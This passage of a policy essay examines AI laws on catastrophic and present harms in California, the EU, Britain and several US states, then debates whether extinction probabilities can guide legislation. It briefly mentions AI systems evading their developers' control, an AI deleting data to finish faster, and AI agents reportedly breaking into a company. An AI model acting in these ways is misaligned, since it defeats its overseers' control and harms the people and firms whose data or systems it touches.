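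Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. KESQ's *Governor Newsom signs bills on AI, child safety, and antisemitism* reports that the same package raised the penalties for distributing deepfake pornography. State agencies also finished two sets of rules that year, on automated decisions and on AI discrimination in employment, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

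But that October Newsom vetoed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated how employers use AI to hire, promote, discipline and fire people. His stated reasons don't support the distraction argument, though the timing seems to fit it well, since he had just signed a law on catastrophe. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive, and thought the bill failed to deal directly with misuse.

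SB 947, a narrower version of the vetoed bill, became law on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, no employer in California may rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, for example from personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

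Newsom rejected a broad bill on catastrophe in 2024 and a broad bill on employment in 2025, and signed a narrower version of each a year later. His dislike of broad duties on business explains both delays, while displacement by catastrophe law would explain only the second. Business groups still opposed the employment bill, SB 947, in 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition and objected that the bill's definitions were too broad.

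State senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 947 and SB 813, one of the two auditing laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, he justified SB 813 by citing "real threats to humanity" from the most powerful AI systems. He got both bills through in a single session, which is direct evidence about how legislators use their time, though from only one senator.

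Under SB 813 the state will accredit independent organisations to assess AI systems. Its companion, AB 1405, will require auditors to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires developers to have an audit. However, a company sued over harm from its model can use an audit as evidence. The audits check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. This could include the law on firing workers as well as the law on catastrophe, so the auditing laws should not be counted as solely about catastrophe or solely about present harms.

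California has been stricter about present harms than about catastrophe. SB 926 created a crime, and SB 947 contains a prohibition. SB 1119, a 2026 law on chatbots and minors, lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm. SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, mostly requires companies to publish plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. This may change. On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued an order asking for expert advice on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. He also asked whether companies should report more losses of control over their models. At present, a loss of control counts as an incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury.

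### Catastrophes far short of extinction

The legislature's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

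- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also set their thresholds for deaths or damage far below extinction. Both states have passed laws on present harms too. New York has required operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and an Illinois law against AI discrimination in employment took effect in January 2026.

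A lawmaker who thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy can still vote for any of these measures on catastrophe, because an attack on a hospital's computers or a chemical plant could kill fifty people without superintelligence. That makes it harder to blame such laws on doomsday stories, but it also means that people who fear extinction cannot cite the laws as proof that legislators share their fear.

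The critics fairly object that the definition leaves out harm spread across many incidents. If a biased program separately refuses loans to ten thousand people, their losses do not count as a catastrophe in California, however large, because the harm must come from a single incident. The definition could also exclude the slow collapse described in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, if no single incident in it met the threshold. A state that passed only a law like SB 53 would not address such harm, so lawmakers have to deal with it through other statutes.

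### The European postponement

The European Union offers stronger evidence for the critics. Its AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to begin that month, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will therefore lack protections they would have had under the original timetable.

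The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and blamed missing technical standards. The Act sets general requirements, for example that a high-risk system be accurate and that people can oversee it. European standards bodies are supposed to work out what these requirements mean in practice, but they were late. Several member states had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

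In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European businesses, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. They got it only for high-risk uses. A simpler explanation than greater EU concern about catastrophe is that there was less to wait for with general-purpose models. The duties on those models had already begun in August 2025, and the Commission had a code of practice ready to show companies how to comply.

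A critic might reply that the code was ready because officials had worked on it first. The Commission finished the code in July 2025 and missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which uses count as high-risk. This is consistent with displacement within the Commission, but it is weak evidence, because separate bodies that did not write the code were responsible for the late standards.

The EU's rules also do not divide neatly into catastrophe and present harm. The Act imposes extra duties on "systemic risk" for the most advanced general-purpose models, and that term covers damage to fundamental rights as well as to public safety. The first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025, were bans on practices such as social scoring and most uses of AI to read workers' emotions. On balance, the postponement is a serious setback for people whom AI harms now, and its known causes are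 late preparation and pressure from business.

### Britain's renamed institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. At the same time, the institute reportedly set aside work on bias and concentrated on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. This is the clearest case here of a government moving resources from a documented harm to severe risks, although it changed an agency's work rather than a statute.

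It is less clear that fear of extinction was responsible. The new name replaced "safety", the word that people worried about extinction tend to use, with "security", which suggests spies and criminals. The institute also formed a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, both of which already harm people. Bias had meanwhile become politically awkward, because the new American administration was hostile to work on it and Britain wanted good relations with Washington. The government may have dropped the subject for that reason, in which case it would have done so regardless of what anyone believed about superintelligence.

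The legal effect was small. The institute does research and has no power to punish anyone, and a British worker rejected by biased software can still bring a claim under the Equality Act. But a claimant needs evidence of how the software behaves, and the institute was well placed to collect it because it had unusual access to the models, so claimants lost a potential source of evidence even if no statute changed.

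### Opponents of both kinds of law

Among American laws on present harms, Colorado's has been weakened the most. In 2024 the state passed an AI Act meant to protect people from discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The AI company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

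xAI is Elon Musk's company, and Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. His case suggests that someone can warn about advanced AI and still run a company that fights a law on discrimination. It does not show that the warning helped to weaken the law. The Justice Department's involvement fits a broader campaign, since President Trump had ordered it in December 2025 to form a task force to challenge state AI laws.

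Utah's HB 286 addressed both catastrophe and present harms. It would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, a child protection plan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". The children's provisions might have survived in a separate bill. If so, Utah lost a law on present harms because it was combined with rules on catastrophe, not because catastrophe drew attention away from those harms.

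Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that could displace state laws on catastrophe rather than those on present harms. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 does, but would leave state rules protecting minors in place. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. At the end of that month, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. If Congress agreed to that division, Utah's legislators would have more time for present harms.

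### How much displacement there has been

California has passed more laws on present harms than on catastrophe, and stricter ones, so the claim that laws on catastrophe have replaced them is false there. Elsewhere, laws on present harms have suffered setbacks that deserve the critics' anger, but mostly because businesses and the Trump administration wanted less regulation. Both have also fought laws on catastrophe, so the critics and the supporters of those laws would often do better as allies.

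A weaker claim remains open, which is that some bills on bias died or were never written because legislators' staff were busy with frontier models. Statutes and veto messages would not show this. The priorities of Britain's institute and the order in which the Commission did its work are reasons to take the possibility seriously. Settling the question would require finding out how committees and regulators divided their time, and which bills sponsors dropped to make room for others.

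## Whether probabilities of AI extinction are reliable enough for law

Even a legislature with time for every AI bill would need some reason to think extinction likely enough to act on, and supporters of laws to prevent it often cite a probability. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. A government that believed him would make preventing this one of its highest priorities.

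In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all such numbers. They object to governments using the forecasts to justify costly restrictions, such as a limit on releasing AI models for anyone to download. They don't object to people forecasting extinction as research, or to companies using the forecasts privately.

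### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor argue by elimination. To convince a sceptic of a probability, a forecaster can derive it from past cases, derive it from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

To estimate the chance that a driver will crash, an insurer looks at a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be a guide, such as drivers in the same city. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but that a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether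 anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers extrapolate from the record of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on inventions and on what governments do, and no accepted theory predicts either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

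The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that forecasters gave in a large tournament on existential risk and found ordinary speculation. For example, an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident, or it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Geoffrey Hinton has come close to conceding their point. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and also that a 10 per cent chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

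I accept much of this as an objection to precise figures. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, estimates should become gradually less reliable as events get stranger, and Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument to show that they become worthless.

### The forecasts

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more. Participants had months to persuade one another and were offered money for doing so, but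 few changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, a more than 150-fold difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures concern a disaster smaller than extinction. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a much higher probability if AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work than if it remains a capable assistant. Most disasters of that size would leave survivors, so the chance of extinction should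 be lower, but we can't tell from these estimates how much lower.

The other main source is AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records their answers. AI Impacts asked researchers the same question again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median estimate had doubled.

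| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
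| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Only one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. People who find the subject alarming may have been more likely to answer, but the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. Self-selection can have a very large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

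Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed the extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned three versions at random in 2023, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and that each produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. That is a fair defence of the extinction question, but the researchers surveyed look less consistent on timing. In 2024 their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing and selection among the weaknesses of such surveys.

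Pooling many answers helps only when people's errors are at least partly independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' agreement with the newest survey does not confirm the survey, because Kauk notes that they probably repeat published polls from their training data. AI researchers also read one another's estimates, so their errors may not be independent either.

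A broader definition of the outcome can also make the estimated probabilities much higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic, even if no one died.

Forecasters agree much more about disasters of the size that statutes cover than about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. California's SB 53 has almost the same threshold for deaths and a far lower one for damage. Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures also have something like a reference class. So even if Narayanan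 and Kapoor are right about extinction, they have given little reason to oppose a law like SB 53.

### Whether a track record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. In their view, past success is therefore not enough reason to trust forecasters who cannot explain their numbers.

Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that he says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is plainly better. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G?

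Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, and a score closer to zero is better. If she says 80 per cent for rain, she scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below ε, and for such an event F's expected advantage is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

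Averaged over all events, including the 99 per cent on which they agree, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the answer at about a hundred million forecasts. Their footnote shows that this depends on giving F and G different events, so that luck can easily hide a tiny difference in skill. They drop the constants from the calculation and arrive at 1/ε⁴. Restoring the constants makes the result worse for anyone hoping to tell the two apart. Each forecaster's score has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two separate scores has a variance of 0.5, and the number needed is 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025², or about two billion. (The 1.645 comes from the 95 per cent requirement.)

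But a sensible tester would give both forecasters the same events, so their scores would be identical whenever they agreed, and the luck would cancel out. The variance of the difference would then fall to about ε²/4, the same size as the advantage, and the number of forecasts needed would fall to 1.645² ÷ 0.000025, or roughly 100,000. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a trillion forecasts are needed, but with shared events this too falls to roughly 100,000.

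The tester could do better still by asking only about rare events, since only 1,000 of those 100,000 make any difference. Gross exaggeration is easier to catch. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each a one in a million chance. If none of the events happens, that is evidence against the first forecaster's figures, which gave that outcome only about a 5 per cent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the systematic overestimation of rare dangers "simply empirically undetectable".

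Their conclusion about extinction still holds, but mainly because of the reference-class problem discussed above, not the mathematics of scoring. No individual will make 100,000 forecasts, and a test with 300 rare events would have to use events such as bank failures and reactor accidents. Someone who is good at judging those may be very bad at judging superintelligence.

They also suspect that the logarithmic rule encourages inflated estimates. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate. More precisely, they say the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range of estimates, when the median might better express what they believe. But the mean is the right number to report here. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be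 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent. Her median is 0.1 per cent, but the probability that the event will happen, given everything she believes, is the mean, about 3.4 per cent.

### The political premise

Even if every estimate of the probability of AI extinction is a guess, a conclusion about law also requires a premise about what states may do. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

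Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them in September 2024 in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He objects that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws and prevent most new ones. Governments have regulated greenhouse gases, pandemics and genetically modified organisms without precise probabilities. He admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

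He is right about the principle as they state it. In 1973 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol while scientists still disagreed about how much harm lead from exhausts was doing. Reasonable people rejected the agency's view, but the refiners still had to obey, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976. Much of ordinary politics works like this. Governments set minimum wages, for example, although reasonable people disagree about how they affect employment.

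The premise has a respectable precedent in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens should justify the use of state power to one another with reasons all could accept, and that these could include scientific conclusions only when they are not controversial. But he meant this chiefly for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and a rule requiring an AI company to report an accident is neither of these.

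I find it hard to reject a weaker principle, that the more a law takes away from people, the better the evidence for it should be, and that others should be able to inspect that evidence. Restrictions on lead meet this standard more easily than restrictions on AI, because nobody doubted that lead was poisonous and doctors could measure it in blood. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this principle when they say that explanation matters most for costly policies and less for low-stakes ones. The principle counts heavily against banning advanced AI based on a survey, but hardly at all against a duty to report accidents. It also need not be as strict as the rules for a trial, where a judge may exclude an expert's unsupported estimate.

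They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. A state does need to justify coercion, but placing the burden of proof on it doesn't make AI any safer. People whom a company exposes to danger without their consent also have a complaint about freedom.

But Narayanan and Kapoor go on to say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can make reliable estimates. They promised to argue for the claim later, and there may be a good argument for it, but it would need the same kind of judgements about unprecedented events that they tell governments to ignore. A low estimate, such as Melanie Mitchell's "very unlikely", needs as much support as a high one.

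### Estimating the danger in parts

Tokson also denies that experts are pulling numbers out of the air. He divides extinction into three components, each with precedents of its own, and multiplies them. The calculation has this form:

P(extinction) = P(supercapable AI) × P(misaligned, if supercapable) × P(extinction, if both).

"Misaligned" means that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Tokson supports the first component by citing tasks such as chess, at which machines already exceed people, and the speed of recent progress. For the second, he cites existing systems that went wrong, including one that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted it all because that was quicker. A far more serious example followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. For the third, he cites the fate of less capable species, which have died out at 100 to 1,000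 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

Tokson's use of animal extinctions answers one part of the unreliability argument well. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected these extinctions as a reference class because they are not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligence. Tokson uses them only to judge what a superintelligence with the wrong goals might do to us once it existed.

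Multiplying the components is a poor way to get a number, though. Estimates of 50, 20 and 30 per cent give a total of 3 per cent, but if each component could lie anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent, the total could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 51 per cent. Tokson's examples do little to narrow this range, because a list of misbehaving systems does not show what share of systems misbehave, and weak systems may be a bad guide to strong ones. Similarly, humans have exterminated many species but live alongside millions of others. The multiplication also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a person deliberately using an obedient AI to make a plague.

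Tokson also relies on expert opinion, saying that a majority of AI experts put the danger at 10 per cent or more. When he wrote this, whether it was true depended on how the survey question was worded, since the 2023 medians were 5 or 10 per cent. In the December 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so his claim is now barely true of those who answered. Portfolio also mentions another study, in which only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, because a person can think a disaster quite possible and still worry more about something else.

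### What rough numbers are good for

Defenders of forecasting point out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor have to say whether the danger is "negligible", and people understand such words very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have wanted a figure about a thousand times smaller, but if she had called herself an optimist without giving the number, they might have thought she agreed with them.

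Stating probabilities as numbers also makes it possible to spot inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose a minister puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and that of a devastating AI cyberattack at one in a hundred, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the possibility of an attack alone contributes 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, to the probability of extinction, which is ten times her total.

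Forecasters can also revise their estimates as evidence arrives. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecast was impressive, but wars have happened before and the question had an answer within weeks, so this success does little to show that anyone can forecast extinction.

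Another of the essay's readers noticed that the usual estimates also don't show how much a particular law would lower the danger, which a legislator needs to know. With an asteroid, scientists can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, and then ask what deflecting it would achieve. With AI, all of the danger comes from what people do, and companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want that. A figure of 10 per cent with no stated conditions therefore includes a guess about future regulation. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That number is astonishing and he may well be badly wrong, but he did state the condition. Two figures from the same person, one with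 a law and one without it, would be more useful to a legislature than another survey.

### When the argument itself is wrong

In 2010 the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and their co-author Anders Sandberg published a formula for a problem that affects reassuring and alarming estimates alike. They were writing about very unlikely disasters, such as the possibility that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. When a scientist calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

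P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose an expert argues that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million. A lawmaker is 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the chance is one in a hundred if it is not. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a million to the lawmaker's estimate, and the possibility that it is unsound contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The lawmaker's total is therefore about a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

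The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but the lawmaker thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of being sound and would otherwise estimate 1 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters must allow for mistakes of this kind, and quote Nick Bostrom on the point. They add that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who uses the formula has to guess part of it. They are right, and the formula therefore cannot show that any particular estimate is correct. But it does rule out taking an extremely high or low probability directly from a single argument that could easily contain an error.

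### Ranges of probability

It is possible to know something about a probability without knowing its exact value. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or blue. At least 10 are known to be red and at least 30 blue, and nobody has looked at the other 60. The chance of drawing a red ball is between 10 and 70 per cent. The evidence doesn't favour any figure within that range, but it does rule out figures outside it, such as 5 or 90 per cent.

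Someone with what philosophers call an imprecise probability holds every credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability) that the evidence allows, rather than just one. This suits cases of deep uncertainty, in which we know what could happen but cannot justify a probability for it. For AI, one might start with the estimates of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent from the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups.

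A lawmaker can then ask whether a measure would be worthwhile at every estimate in the range. If an incident-reporting duty would be worthwhile whenever the danger exceeded 0.05 per cent, the two groups could both vote for it without settling their disagreement. Tokson would go further and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates" that help even if the danger is negligible. The reader who challenged them on uncertainty wanted such policies to help if the danger is high as well, which seems fair.

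But estimates of the risk from AI don't come from counting anything. The Institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so their two figures describe the opinions of two groups and don't set firm limits on the true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that policymakers should treat two identical estimates differently if one has better evidence behind it or if reasonable people disagree less about it. For extinction from AI, the evidence is weak and the disagreement is wide. A range that reflects this uncertainty might run from nearly zero to well above 20 per cent, and the wider the range, the fewer laws will be justified at both ends. A ban on building superintelligence might be plainly worthwhile at 20 per cent, while at 0.12 per cent the case for it would depend on how much weight a small chance of extinction deserves.

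## Small probabilities, very large losses

When critics call extinction from AI improbable, people who want laws to prevent it usually reply that an improbable disaster can still be worth preventing if it would be bad enough. Most people accept this reasoning for smaller dangers. Most homeowners, for example, insure their houses against fire even though few houses burn down.

### Big bang, low bar

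In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks public debate needs a reminder of this as catchy as "correlation is not causation", and offers his title as one. He believes *Nature*'s editors overlooked the principle in their 2023 editorial.

His main comparison is with the *Challenger* disaster, which killed seven people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers repeated their warning about the seals and argued for hours against launching. The company's managers at first recommended a delay, but gave way when NASA officials objected. One official asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about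 1 in 100.

AI could kill eight billion people, so Price wants a much stricter standard than NASA's. He suggests that of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He calls that rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

The comparison with flying is very crude. A risk per flight can't be applied to AI until someone says what corresponds to a flight, which might be a year of development or the release of one model. Price also applies his own principle only partly. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, so if the acceptable risk fell in proportion to the number of deaths, AI would have to be tens of millions of times safer than a flight, and nobody could show that about any technology.

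Price also thinks the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a real threat of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so Price thinks anyone who wants to set the threat aside, even an expert on AI, has to meet an exceedingly high standard.

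Price's standard is right for the claim that the danger can be ignored. But opponents of a particular law usually claim only that it would do more harm than good, and Price gives no reason to hold that claim to the same standard. A mistaken ban on advanced AI could also be very harmful. Criminal courts treat wrongful coercion as a worse error than failing to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor take the same view of restricting AI.

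Price answers two objections. The first is that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. He replies that the difference is one of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and risk managers often have to rely on rough, disputed estimates from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second objection is that if tiny probabilities count, a sufficiently terrible threat could justify stopping almost anything. Price thinks this is a reasonable point but irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Whether he is right depends on which probability is relevant.

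### A test for laws

American courts have long used a similar rule for carelessness. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Richard Posner, another federal appeals judge, applied similar reasoning to the end of civilisation in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), Posner argued that cost-benefit analysis is useful for such risks even when the estimates are only wide bounds or "slightly informed speculation", and that governments should be doing substantially more. A hostile review in Mises Daily reports that he wanted a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of each scientific project that might cause a catastrophe, and that he priced human extinction at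 $600 trillion. In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner complains that the law was doing little to control them.

Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they were decades away. His closest example was a particle accelerator that might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the upper bound on this risk at 1 in 500,000 a year, or at 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion under other assumptions. At the dollar value Posner put on extinction, the highest of these bounds implies an expected loss of $12 billion a year, and the lowest implies $1,200. Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that such analysis "is only useful if the risk is non-zero", but nobody can prove that a risk is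 exactly zero. Parson found Posner's case for giving these dangers more attention persuasive, but thought Posner developed his general method thinly and applied it unevenly.

The test for an AI law can be written as

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of extinction from AI each year, r is the share of that risk the law would remove, L is the loss if extinction happened, and C is what the law costs each year. The law passes if the left side is larger. Both sides have to cover the same period. As Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, points out about tsunamis, the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected loss and not the total. Annual figures can look deceptively small, though. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites an official estimate of 0.33 per cent a year for the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005, which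 comes to almost 10 per cent over thirty years.

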